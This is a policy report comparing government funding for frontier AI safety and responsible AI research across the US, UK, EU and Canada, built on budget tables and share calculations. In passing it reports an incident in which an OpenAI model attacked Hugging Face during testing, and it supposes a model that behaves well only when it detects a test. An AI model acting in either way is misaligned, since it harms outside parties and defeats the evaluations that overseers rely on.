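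The Digital Europe Programme, a separate EU fund for deploying digital technology, reportedly pays for the €9 million tender (BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025)). If so, the tender can be added to Horizon Europe spending without double counting. Spread over three years, it would come to about €3 million a year. Adding the estimated cost of the safety staff would bring the EU's identifiable spending on frontier risk to roughly €8 million to €9 million a year. By comparison, UK AISI was to receive £60 million in 2026/27.

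The two bodies differ less in what they can do than in how much money they have. UK AISI depends mainly on companies' willingness to provide their models. The AI Office has been able to demand information and, where necessary, access to a model since it gained its full enforcement powers in August 2026. This legal power costs little and can replace some of the work of persuading companies to cooperate. But the office still needs people who can test the models, and its small budget is most likely to limit it there.

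### Responsible AI at UKRI

Britain has run large national programmes on trustworthy AI instead of many small topics. The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme began in 2020 with £33 million from UKRI, a little over £8 million a year if spread over four years. It supported a hub led by the University of Southampton and research groups at other universities. The researchers studied systems that act without constant human direction, such as delivery drones and driverless cars. They examined how to check that these systems behave as intended, how to keep them secure, when people should trust them, and who should be held responsible for accidents.

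In *Transforming our world with AI* (2021), UKRI made "responsible and trustworthy AI technologies" one of the aims of its AI research. Times Higher Education's *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project* (2023) reports that UKRI backed this aim on 14 June 2023 with more than £50 million, including £31 million for Responsible AI UK. Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton leads the programme, which aims to find out how AI can become more responsible and to give policymakers evidence for regulation.

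Much of Responsible AI UK's work is connecting people who already do this research. The University of Southampton lists partnerships with government, business and research centres abroad among its plans, and the University of Cambridge describes the goal as a British and international "ecosystem" for responsible AI. This can spread good methods quickly, but money spent on conferences and partnerships can't fund new tests of biased software. The programme's *UK RAi Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes work on reducing bias in data and systems, and joint projects in India and with American researchers.

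Responsible AI UK's £31 million averages £7.75 million a year if it lasts four years, or £6.2 million if it lasts five. Either way, the programme costs about the same per year as Trustworthy Autonomous Systems did. The two ran partly at different times, so adding £33 million and £31 million would misrepresent a single year's funding.

The Arts and Humanities Research Council, part of UKRI, also runs the BRAID programme. It places researchers in government departments and regulators, where they work on AI regulation, intellectual property and public trust (*Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*). The British Academy pays part of the cost. Unlike most grant-holders, these researchers work directly with the officials who can use their results.

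### No fixed sum in the new strategy

UKRI's first AI strategy, published in February 2026, makes "championing responsible and trustworthy AI" one of six priorities. UKRI divides the strategy's £1.6 billion only by year and broad purpose, with no separate sum for that priority.

| Financial year | AI for government and social priorities | AI in support of innovative companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
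| 2026/27 | £143m | £101m | £244m |
| 2027/28 | £254m | £109m | £363m |
| 2028/29 | £340m | £115m | £455m |
| 2029/30 | £397m | £127m | £524m |
| Four years | £1,133m | £452m | £1,584m |

(UKRI rounds each figure, so some totals differ slightly from the sums of their parts.)

The budget averages about £400 million a year, but it more than doubles in three years, with nearly all the growth in the first column. Most of that money will go through the research councils, so it is the more likely source of university grants for studying responsible AI. However, it also has to fund everything from new algorithms to AI for drug discovery.

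When the government announced the strategy, it repeated two earlier funding promises of up to £137 million for using AI in science and £36 million for a supercomputer in Cambridge. It made no similar promise for responsible AI, and UKRI did not name a successor to either of its two Southampton-led programmes.

UKRI's AI strategy proposes a new method of funding, with single programmes that bring together researchers, regulators and the organisations that will use a system. UKRI wants regulated industries, by 2031, to be using AI that has been checked for safety, fairness and accountability. It plans to support technical work on safety, explanations, bias and assurance (gathering evidence that a system does what its makers claim), along with social research on how organisations can use AI responsibly.

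In a joint programme, for example, a company with software that detects skin cancer might work with a university and the medical regulator from the start. The university tests the software on patients with different skin colours, and the regulator explains what evidence it would need before allowing hospitals to use the software. Under separate grants, the university might publish its results after the company had finished the product, or measure something the regulator did not need. However, the company's timetable and interests may shape joint research. A university team that depends on the company for data may find it hard to conclude that the product should not go on sale.

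UKRI also wants all the AI projects it funds to develop AI responsibly, and will make the necessary tools and training compulsory "where appropriate". This could improve far more projects than a £31 million programme can reach, but it would also make the spending harder to trace, as it is in Horizon Europe.

If UKRI kept spending £7.75 million a year on a dedicated responsible AI programme, the programme's share of its targeted AI budget would fall from 3.2% in 2026/27 to 1.5% in 2029/30. To keep the share constant, UKRI would have to raise annual spending to about £16.6 million by 2029/30. A falling share would not necessarily mean less research, since other programmes may take on more of it, but the published budget does not show whether this is happening.

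UKRI reorganised its whole budget for the four years from 2026/27, and warns that the new figures are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Responsible AI research may also receive funding from outside the £1.6 billion. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of Britain's computer science, has £1,170 million over the same period for grants on topics that researchers propose. UKRI has promised a delivery plan for the AI strategy, which would be the natural place to set a separate budget for responsible AI.

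### British researchers and European grants

Since the UK became an associated country in January 2024, its universities have competed for Horizon Europe grants on almost the same terms as universities in EU member states. DSIT plans to spend £8.716 billion on EU programmes over the four years to 2029/30. This is separate from UKRI's budget, which includes £1.6 billion for AI.

This payment covers all of Horizon Europe as well as Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, so it does not measure British spending on AI. For 2026/27 alone it comes to £2,121 million, almost nine times UKRI's targeted AI budget for that year. If it were counted as AI research, it would dwarf every other British figure.

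Double counting happens when a British university wins a share of a European grant. Suppose a consortium receives €4 million for a project on explaining medical AI, and a university in Leeds gets €600,000 of it. The EU's total already includes the full €4 million, so adding the €600,000 to the British total counts that money twice.

The simplest solution is to count each grant under the body that awards it. The €4 million then counts entirely as EU spending, and neither Leeds's share nor Britain's payment into Horizon Europe appears in the British total. This slightly understates Britain's contribution, because its taxpayers helped to fund the grant. The alternative is to estimate how much of Britain's payment goes to trustworthy AI and move that amount from the EU total to the British one. That would be fairer to Britain, but the estimate would be weak because Britain pays into the whole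 programme rather than particular topics.

If the totals are meant to show how much money British researchers have to spend, the €600,000 belongs in the British total, as long as the EU total is reduced to €3.4 million.

If Leeds had joined a project in 2022, before Britain's association, the British government's temporary guarantee scheme would have paid its share, on top of the EU's grant to the other partners. Such payments belong in the British total, and the EU's figure needs no reduction.

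## How the money divides in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

UK AISI has £60 million for 2026/27, excluding the money promised in October 2026. Responsible AI UK, the main British programme set up to make AI fairer and more accountable, costs up to £7.75 million a year. On those two figures, frontier risk gets almost eight times as much as present harms. But ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, at nearly £15 million a year, could count towards either total. In the United States, programmes that could count towards either total receive several times as much as all the others combined. The split therefore depends on how people classify the programmes.

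### Sorting by stated purpose

This section classifies each programme by the main purpose stated in the document that set it up, such as a call for proposals, a ministerial announcement or an instruction from Congress. A programme is frontier risk (F) if its main purpose is to reduce severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models, and present harms (P) if its main purpose is to reduce harm from systems already in use. It is dual-purpose (D) if the document states both aims, or states the aim of improving a property, such as robustness, that reduces both kinds of harm.

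The count excludes programmes with another main purpose. HM Treasury describes the AI Economics Institute's work as understanding how AI will change jobs and industry, which fits none of the three groups. The same release lists £60 million for a scheme that buys new products for the health service and for "AI security, assurance and safe adoption". Some of that will probably pay for useful safety research, but nobody has said how much, and the scheme's main purpose is to help British companies win government contracts. The scheme's size is also uncertain, as techUK puts it at £80 million.

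Sorting by purpose lets anyone check the result against a public document, while sorting by results would mean waiting years and then reading thousands of papers. The disadvantage is that funders choose their words partly to please ministers or legislators, and can change them without changing the work. Where a remit has changed, the rule uses the one in force in the year concerned.

According to Gates and Szakal, the US institute tests for threats including cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats, but it also studies leading Chinese models and the general state of AI progress. Its whole budget counts here as spending on frontier risk because testing is its main work, so the American figure for frontier risk is slightly too high.

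Five other cases are harder.

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is dual-purpose. NSF's call cited the rapid growth and new abilities of AI systems, and covered both general models that developers later adapt to many fields and fields such as health care, where people already use AI. For some systems, it wanted researchers to study a model's internal logic to find unexpected behaviour that external tests would miss. That could expose a medical tool that relies on the wrong part of a scan, or a general-purpose model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Classifying the programme by its winning projects instead of its call would give a different answer, because about half of them concern physical equipment. The programme's total of $5.0 million to $6.7 million a year also includes charitable money. If NSF paid half, the public part would be $2.5 million to $3.3 million a year.

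The $45 million that NIST spends on AI outside the US institute is the most important hard case because of its size. Congress said only that the money was to continue NIST's AI research and "measurement science", and named no particular harm. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House of Representatives list innovation, interpretability, testing, security and evaluation among the work they want NIST to do, and argue that this work keeps America ahead. Measurement research can show that face recognition fails more often for some groups, or that a model is easy to trick into helping with a cyberattack. We therefore count the money as dual-purpose, but with less confidence than the others, because some of it may only help companies sell AI. The calculations below give the American result with and without it.

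Safeguarded AI also counts as dual-purpose. It addresses frontier risk, but ARIA plans to test the method on tasks such as running an electricity grid, where ordinary software also fails.

The European Commission's €36 million funding topic on robustness, energy efficiency and transparency is also classed as dual-purpose. Counting the full amount overstates the funding for trustworthy AI, since at most €16 million could go to research on transparency and on AI's effects on groups of people.

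UK AISI's work on criminal misuse presents the opposite problem. It covers fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, but this report counts the institute's whole budget as spending on frontier risk because that is its main purpose. There is no published cost for each team, so the best check is to assume a high figure for the work on present harms and see whether the conclusion changes.

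### The frontier share, worked through for Britain

Because dual-purpose money belongs to both sides, the share that goes to frontier risk is a range. The lower end counts none of the dual-purpose money as frontier risk, and the upper end counts all of it:

- lower end = F / (F + P + D)
- upper end = (F + D) / (F + P + D)

For Britain in 2026/27, F is UK AISI's £60 million. P is Responsible AI UK's £7.75 million a year, if the programme lasts four years. D is Safeguarded AI's £14.75 million a year, if its £59 million is also spread over four years. The total is £82.5 million. F alone is 73% of the total, which is the lower end of the range, and F and D together are 91%, which is the upper end.

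The two ends of the range differ by the dual-purpose share, which is 18% of the money. Someone who considers Safeguarded AI a frontier programme would count its £14.75 million under F and get a single figure of 91%.

Suppose UK AISI spends a quarter of its budget on fraud, child abuse and other present harms, which is probably an overestimate. F falls to £45 million and P rises to £22.75 million, so the range becomes 55% to 72%. The lower end would drop below 50% only if the institute spent almost a third of its budget on present harms.

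The £120 million promised in October 2026 moves the share in the opposite direction. If it adds £30 million a year from 2026/27, the range is 80% to 93%. The main comparison leaves this money out because HM Treasury gave no period for it.

### Two snapshots

The table applies the same rule to all three places. For the United States, "2023–24" means fiscal year 2024. "2026–27" means fiscal year 2026, because Congress had passed no full-year budget for 2027 by early December and the stopgap law funds agencies at roughly the 2026 rate. British figures are for 2023/24 and 2026/27. European figures are for grants that were probably running in each period, assuming grants last three to four years.

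Each sum has its stage beside it. A blank cell means that no comparable figure exists.

| Programme | Group | 2023–24 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| US institute | F | Up to $10m, appropriated | $11.0m, allocated |
| Other AI research at NIST | D | | $45.0m, allocated |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | D | $5.0m–$6.7m, offered | $5.0m–$6.7m, offered |
| Fairness in AI | P | $3.3m, offered | Probably ended |
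| TRAILS | P | $4.0m, awarded (estimate) | $4.0m, awarded (estimate) |
| **United Kingdom** | | | |
| UK AISI | F | £50m, allocated (two-year average) | £60m, allocated |
| Safeguarded AI | D | | £14.75m, allocated |
| Trustworthy Autonomous Systems | D | £8.25m, awarded | Probably ended |
| Responsible AI UK | P | £6.2m–£7.75m, awarded | £6.2m–£7.75m, awarded |
| **European Union** | | | |
| AI Office safety staff and tender | F | | €8m–€9m, part estimated and part offered |
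| Robustness, efficiency and transparency (2021 topic) | D | €9m–€12m, offered | Probably ended |
| Explainable AI, digital humanism and standards (2024 topics) | D | Not started | €5.6m–€7.5m, offered |
| Bias in AI (2021 topic) | P | €2.5m–€3.3m, offered | Ended or ending |
| Human-friendly AI (2024 topic) | P | Not started | €2.5m–€3.3m, offered |

The £50 million for UK AISI is based on the assumption that the institute and the taskforce before it had spent all of their initial £100 million by March 2025. Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, like Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, is dual-purpose because methods of checking that a drone behaves as intended may help with more capable systems. The British list may be incomplete because DSIT published details of only £55.4 billion of its £58.5 billion research budget to 2029/30, leaving out programmes it had not settled.

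The largest omission is the European call of January 2026, which offers €221.8 million for trustworthy AI services, data services and strategic autonomy. Spread over three to four years, that is €55 million to €74 million a year, several times the total of the other European entries. Most of the money may be unrelated to research on trustworthy AI, and the Commission has not said how much is related. Counting the whole call as dual-purpose would give a European range of about 10% to 96%, which is too wide to be useful.

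The British frontier share was 76% to 88% in 2023–24 and 73% to 91% in 2026–27. These percentages use the higher figure wherever the table gives a range. The share changed little because Safeguarded AI, a larger programme, took the place of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems.

Without NIST's $45 million, the American share rose from between 42% and 70% to between 51% and 82%. Most of the change came from the end of Fairness in AI, a small programme on present harms. If it had continued at $3.3 million a year, the lower end would have risen from 42% to only 44%. The institute's budget grew by only $1 million, so the higher share does not show that the government shifted its priorities to frontier risk.

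That comparison has to exclude NIST's $45 million because there is no matching figure for 2024. Including it in only one year would create a false drop in the lower end from 42% to 16%.

Europe's range for 2026–27 is 45% to 83%. The earlier snapshot has no figure for frontier risk because the AI Office did not open until 2024. The later figure for frontier risk is based partly on an estimate of what 40 staff cost.

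### Is the US institute's budget one-eighth of its British counterpart's?

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the American institute receives $10 million a year, "about one-eighth" of the British institute's annual budget (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the same figure for each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026.

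Checking the fraction requires an exchange rate from about the same date. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, a Hürriyet Daily News report on the British announcement of late October 2026, converts £120 million to $161 million, or $1.34 to the pound. The newspaper's rate is unofficial but accurate enough for this comparison. The table shows how many times larger the British budget is.

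| British budget | In dollars | Compared with $10m | Compared with $11m |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60m (2026/27) | $80.5m | 8.1 times | 7.3 times |
| £66m (2025/26) | $88.6m | 8.9 times | 8.1 times |
| £90m (average, if the new money covers four years) | $120.8m | 12.1 times | 11.0 times |
| £100m (if the new money covers three years from 2027/28) | $134.2m | 13.4 times | 12.2 times |

The claim holds for the budgets in force. The US figure is about one-eighth of the UK figure if £60 million is compared with the $10 million that Congress mentioned, or £66 million with the $11.0 million that NIST allocated. Comparing £60 million with $11.0 million gives about one-seventh, and comparing £66 million with $10 million gives about one-ninth. A weaker pound changes the ratio little. At $1.25 to the pound, £60 million is 7.5 times $10 million.

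The fraction AP published was already going out of date, because the British government had announced an extra £120 million two weeks earlier. Once that money arrives, the American budget will be about one-eleventh to one-thirteenth of the British one unless Congress raises it. The Trump administration's request for 2027 is $28 million in NIST's slides and $27 million in its budget submission. If Congress approves the request, the American budget will be about one-third of a British budget of £60 million, or one-fifth of one of £100 million.

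Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill to put the US institute into law, told a House hearing that it would eventually need close to $100 million a year. That is about £75 million, which is more than UK AISI's original plan for any year to 2030 but less than its likely budget with the new money.

The ratio of eight to one also leaves out the rest of NIST, so it compares the two institutes and not the two countries. A British official who wants to know how well a face recognition system works may have to pay for the research from another budget, while an American official can use work from NIST's general AI programme. Adding that programme's budget to the institute's gives $56.0 million, or 70% of £60 million. The British and American totals still aren't equivalent, because most of NIST's staff don't test frontier models.

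### Three ways to count

The ranges so far cover labelled programmes, which are described in their title or call as being about AI safety, trustworthy AI or something similar. The figures change when other money is included or when institutes' spending on themselves is excluded. The table shows these changes one at a time, starting from the labelled programmes in 2026–27.

| What counts | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
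|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled programmes only | 51% to 82% | 73% to 91% | 45% to 83% |
| With NIST's general AI research | 16% to 94% | | |
| With ordinary grants, at an assumed 10% of the funder's AI total | 13% to 95% | 56% to 93% | |
| Without institutes' own staff and computing | 16% to 69% | 18% to 72% | 22% to 76% |

**Ordinary grants.** Nobody knows what share of ordinary grant money pays for research on trustworthy AI, so the estimate assumes 10%, and the upper end treats all of that 10% as dual-purpose. The share is applied to the $635.65 million that NSF spent on AI in 2024 and to UKRI's £244 million for targeted AI programmes in 2026/27, which may already include Responsible AI UK. The European cell is blank because Horizon Europe has no comparable total for AI.

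In the United States, a small amount of money in ordinary grants would change the conclusion. The institute has $11.0 million and the other labelled programmes have $10.7 million, so adding more than $300,000 a year in ordinary grants would take the lower end of the institute's share below half. That is about what one of the smaller Safe Learning-Enabled Systems projects could cost. Ordinary grants for making AI reliable, private or easy to explain almost certainly total much more.

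The British conclusions are more robust. To bring the low end of the range for UK AISI's share below half, UKRI would have to put about 15% of its targeted AI budget into trustworthy AI, beyond the labelled programme. With another £30 million a year for UK AISI, UKRI would have to put in about 28%. Either is possible, since responsible AI is one of the programme's six priorities, but UKRI has also promised to spend the money on drug discovery, new algorithms and many other things.

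Some people prefer to leave out staff and computing and compare only the money that reaches outside researchers, since it supports new academic work. UK AISI gives roughly £5 million a year in grants. The US institute doesn't publish a breakdown of its $11.0 million budget, but in NIST's plan for 2027, research contracts make up $3.0 million of an increase of $16 million to $17 million. That is a little under a fifth, and the same share of the present budget would be about $2 million. The EU figure is the AI Office's tender of about €3 million a year.

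On this count, frontier risk no longer has a clear majority of the money in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. The range for its share starts at about a fifth or less in all three, and in each case either side could be larger.

The method is biased, though, because it removes the salary of an institute scientist who tests a model but keeps the salary of a university researcher who does the same work on a grant. A fair version would remove wages from both sides, but the funders don't publish how much of their grants goes on wages. An institute's money is also mostly for staff. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the same hearing as Obernolte that people able to test advanced models could easily earn more in private companies. He wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty" in government, which requires a larger budget for salaries.

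Computing is a separate problem because much of the spending on it appears in other budgets. UK AISI uses national machines that UKRI pays for. Congress set aside $30 million of NSF's 2026 money for the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing, data and models, according to Federal Budget IQ. That is nearly three times the US institute's budget. The table excludes this money because most users of the pilot presumably want to do research with AI rather than make it safer. Counting the whole sum as dual-purpose would widen the American range for labelled programmes from 51%–82% to 21%–92%.

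### Which conclusions hold

Britain's institute is much better funded than America's by every measure. It has seven to nine times as much money under current budgets, and its £5 million for outside grants and contracts is about three times the estimated American figure. The planned American increase would narrow the gap but not close it.

Programmes dedicated to present harms are small in all three places, and none grew between the snapshots. The table lists at most $7.3 million a year for the United States in 2023–24 and $4.0 million in 2026–27. At both dates, it lists £7.75 million or less for Britain and about €3 million for the EU. Ordinary grants would add to these sums, perhaps by a lot, but governments have not protected that money with a separate budget. Where research on bias depends on ordinary grants, a new director can favour other subjects without closing a programme.

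Britain probably spends most of its identifiable money in this field on frontier risk. That holds even if a quarter of UK AISI's work concerns present harms, or if a tenth of UKRI's targeted AI budget goes to trustworthy AI. It may not hold if both are true, and it does not hold if the total excludes spending on the institute's own staff and computing.

No such statement can safely be made about the United States or the European Union, because the result depends on what is counted. The American range is 16% to 94% if it includes NIST's general AI research, and the European range is almost as wide if it includes the 2026 call. Critics can cite labelled programmes to argue that frontier risk takes most of the American money, or NSF's ordinary grants to argue the opposite.

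The ranges could narrow if NIST published a breakdown of its $45 million by purpose and the Commission did the same for its €221.8 million. Those two sums cause more uncertainty than all the other hard cases together.

### Canada

Canada is a useful test because it also set up a safety institute and has long funded AI research publicly. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is abbreviated CAISI, as the US institute was from June 2025 until its second renaming. A report that "CAISI" has $50 million therefore probably means Canadian dollars over five years, not US dollars in one year.

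The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) announced an initial C$50 million over five years for the institute, or C$10 million a year. The institute has a small office in the industry ministry and pays for two streams of work. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, carries out projects on official priorities such as cybersecurity. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs a programme in which researchers propose their own subjects.

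The research programme takes more than half of the money. CIFAR received C$27 million for it, or C$5.4 million a year, to address "both the short and long-term risk of AI systems". Its examples include evaluating advanced models, but also privacy, detecting AI-generated content and using AI safely in high-risk settings, so it is plainly dual-purpose under the sorting rule. When the institute opened, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, questioned whether it would give priority to the most serious risks from the next generation of AI, a doubt that would hardly have applied to UK AISI.

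There is no good figure for responsible AI research to compare with the institute's budget, so this report leaves the Canadian figure for present harms blank. The government described the institute as part of a C$2.4 billion package to help researchers and businesses "develop and adopt AI responsibly". The institute's C$50 million is 2% of that package. But the package is mainly for developing and using AI. As with the title of the 2021 European call, the word "responsibly" doesn't mean that the money funds research on bias or errors.

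If only the institute is counted, the formula gives a frontier share of 0% to 100%, since all the money could be dual-purpose. Two announcements in 2026 changed that range. In June the government promised another C$50 million to expand the institute, including its technical research and model evaluations, according to Mondaq's *Canada’s AI For All Strategy* (2026). In September Canada promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million to LawZero, a research organisation in Montréal, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026).

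LawZero wants to build what it calls Scientist AI, a system that reasons openly and gives answers based on evidence but has no goals of its own (LawZero, 2026). One planned use is as a guardrail for today's most capable models. For example, it might estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the chance were too high. The programme therefore counts as frontier-risk research, although part of the money will pay for computing and an office in Berlin. The C$300 million that LawZero announced is a maximum, and it is twice what Canada has promised because it includes the German money.

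Neither new sum has a stated period. If both cover five years, Canada would give LawZero C$30 million a year and the institute C$20 million, which would put the frontier share at 60% to 100%. This range is similar to the British one, but it depends on the single large award to LawZero. It also leaves out research on present harms, for which there is no total.

Canada's new strategy deals with many present harms through law. Mondaq lists planned legislation on privacy and on online harms, including algorithmic bias, and a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products. Enforcing a privacy law can protect people without appearing in any research budget, although regulators may need research to tell whether a product discriminates.

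## Arguments over how governments should divide the money

Few people in this debate propose a particular split. OpenAI wants "sufficient funding" for the US institute, and critics of UK AISI's narrower remit want the government to deal with bias, but neither gives a figure. Most argue for spending more on one subject. Whether the other should then get less depends on whether the two compete for the same money.

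### The case for frontier testing

OpenAI's proposal for a US law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), contains all three premises of the case for larger safety institutes. A similar plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would turn the US institute into a larger "CAISI+" focused on large-scale risks.

1. Severe harm from advanced AI is possible soon.

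OpenAI points to models' growing abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and to early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. In his February 2025 letter, Kyle described a clear upward trend over 18 months in the abilities most relevant to national security. Supporters can now also cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which one of its models attacked Hugging Face, a company that provides AI tools. According to FedScoop, Obernolte told a House hearing that week that the attack made the US institute's work more urgent.

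Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that such abilities will lead quickly to catastrophe. They argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that powerful technologies spread slowly because organisations must change how they work, and that this slow spread leaves time to notice problems. But the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. One incident is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, so it justifies some spending on testing but is not enough to determine how much.

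2. Only the state has the clearances and access to test for such harm.

OpenAI argues that no company can match the government's classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers. If a model explains how to make a toxic chemical but gets one step wrong, a tester needs to know whether that step is where amateurs usually fail, and the answer may be secret. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, argues that California and other US states also lack the expertise and access for this kind of testing.

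However, private testers can do part of this work. The European Commission hired a group led by FAR.AI to develop tests for weapons risks. Even if only a government can do the rest, it doesn't have to use a safety institute. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), the White House put the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, in charge of evaluating frontier risks, while OpenAI preferred the civilian institute.

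A civilian institute can work more openly with universities and foreign partners. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But their independence depends on the government. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes how officials at the US institute were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others hope the closer connection will bring the institute more money.

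3. Current budgets are too small for the job.

Twenty-six organisations asked the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee in April 2026 to increase NIST's funding, including for AI research and the US institute. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), sets no funding target. They argue mainly that NIST's work helps America compete, and add that any federal system for governing AI will need sound standards and test methods. The signatories have different reasons for wanting the increase.

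| Signatories | Their interest |
|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI, The AI Policy Network, The Alliance for Secure AI, The Future Society, Transformative Futures Institute | Safer advanced AI is central to their work. FAR.AI also tests models and could win government contracts. |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy, Public Knowledge, New America's Open Technology Institute, ForHumanity, AI Commons, Grefenstette Center for Ethics in Technology | They want AI to respect rights or serve the public, and can use NIST's methods to hold companies to account. ForHumanity develops criteria for audits. |
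| Carnegie Mellon University, UC Berkeley, EleutherAI | They do AI research and could work with NIST or receive its grants. |
| Workday, Trustible, Imbue, Leela AI, Software & Information Industry Association, The Alliance for Digital Innovation | They sell technology or represent companies that do. Common standards can reassure customers, and Trustible sells software for managing AI risks. |
| Institute for Progress, Third Way, Inclusive Abundance Action, Agentic Futures Initiative | They promote policies on technology or economic growth, and a stronger NIST may help them achieve their aims. |

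The signatories may be right even though they have an interest in the outcome, but they give no example of a test that the institute had to abandon for lack of money. Their letter is better evidence of how broad the support is than of a funding shortage.

OpenAI has a larger commercial interest. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when Sam Altman, its chief executive, asked for more testing money in June. Government requirements could reduce the industry's profits by delaying new models. OpenAI's June proposal would require the institute to test the most capable models before release but would not let it block them. If the institute missed a deadline, the company could release its model anyway. OpenAI also wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks.

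By September the company had taken a stricter position. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that OpenAI wanted compulsory rules, including evaluation "gates" before deployment, and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. If such rules pass, a slow and understaffed tester could delay OpenAI's products, which gives the company another reason to support the institute's budget.

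The institutes' results are a better test of whether their budgets are too small. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) notes that the documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the US institute. By Transformer's count, UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. This funding ratio is lower than AP's eight to one because Transformer includes the US institute's money from the Technology Modernization Fund. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds AI safety research.

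Money explains only part of this difference. The White House removed the US institute's new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments. The institute had tested Anthropic's model, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to block Mythos and Fable. A larger budget would not have changed these events. NIST also left $12.8 million of its 2025 AI money uncommitted, more than the institute's annual budget, so understaffing or slow management may have held back NIST's AI work more than a lack of money did.

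Compulsory testing would make the case for a larger American budget much stronger. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that OpenAI's proposed requirement could be enforced only as far as the government's institute had the capacity to test models. Suppose the law allowed 30 days for an evaluation and each one occupied a team for all 30. If five companies finished models in the same month, an institute with two teams could evaluate only two, and the other three companies could release their models untested. The institute would need five teams that month, even if some had little to do the next.

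Nobody knows how much this would cost. When Obernolte withdrew his proposal for $100 million a year, he conceded that nobody could yet say exactly what the institute needed, Roll Call reports. UK AISI's record is a good reason to keep funding it at about £60 million a year, but the weaknesses it found on that budget do not show what another £120 million will achieve.

### The case for research on present harms

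People who want more research on present harms also rely on three premises. Most of these people work for research institutes and charities that study such harms, so they too could benefit from the money.

1. These harms are already documented.

Oduro, a policy manager at the American research institute Data & Society, argues in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025) that governments are moving research attention away from "AI's most documented harms" while cutting research funding in general. In Britain, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said he was "deeply concerned" when UK AISI dropped its focus on bias in 2025. According to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and doubted that the government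 still had a plan for harms outside the institute's new remit.

Kyle replied to similar concerns by pointing to other work in his department, including AI assurance. He gave no budget for that work, so his answer shows only that the department was still working on bias.

Good documentation of these harms can also be an argument against more research, because the causes of some are already known. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for instance, spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits while unemployed for the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government then demanded repayment of benefits that the person had been entitled to. Officials could have avoided this mistake without new research by following the law and checking their arithmetic.

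Software that learns from data is harder to check because its mistakes may affect only certain groups and an update can introduce new mistakes. Research is most useful for this kind of software, while better enforcement may do more about errors that people already understand.

2. The victims cannot pay for the research.

People whom software wrongly rejects for a flat or a job may never learn why, and they rarely lose enough money to make paying for an expert study worthwhile. Thousands of them could share the cost, but they would first have to find one another. They can sometimes sue together or get help from a charity, but only after the harm has happened, and their lawyers need the kind of evidence that research provides.

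This is a good reason for public funding, but it applies equally to frontier risk, because the future victims of an AI-assisted epidemic can't pay for research today either.

3. Companies have little reason to pay for it.

Employers pay for recruitment software, not the applicants it may wrongly reject. A company that finds bias in its software may have to make expensive changes and may give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, raised a related concern about the data that companies use to train models. He argued that if the government stopped examining the subject, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

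Companies pay for some of this research. Amazon, for example, shared the cost of NSF's Fairness in AI programme. Discrimination law and cautious customers also give companies reasons to find mistakes. But a company can choose questions that suit it and keep embarrassing answers private. AI developers have similar reasons to avoid some research on frontier risk, although OpenAI and charitable funders have given that field millions of pounds. The premise therefore slightly favours research on present harms, because companies are less likely to fund research that mainly helps the applicants they rejected.

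### Resilience to both kinds of harm

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different reason to shift money from tests of dangerous abilities to research on resilience. They consider catastrophe unlikely but want society to be able to limit the damage from failures and recover from them.

1. Nobody can predict exactly how AI will fail.

Testers usually look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. A hospital may suffer from an attack that no tester tried, or from an ordinary software update that makes its AI tool miss urgent cases. Testers can reply that they also look for unexpected behaviour, and that a warning before release is worth having even if it covers only some dangers.

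2. The same defences work against many kinds of failure.

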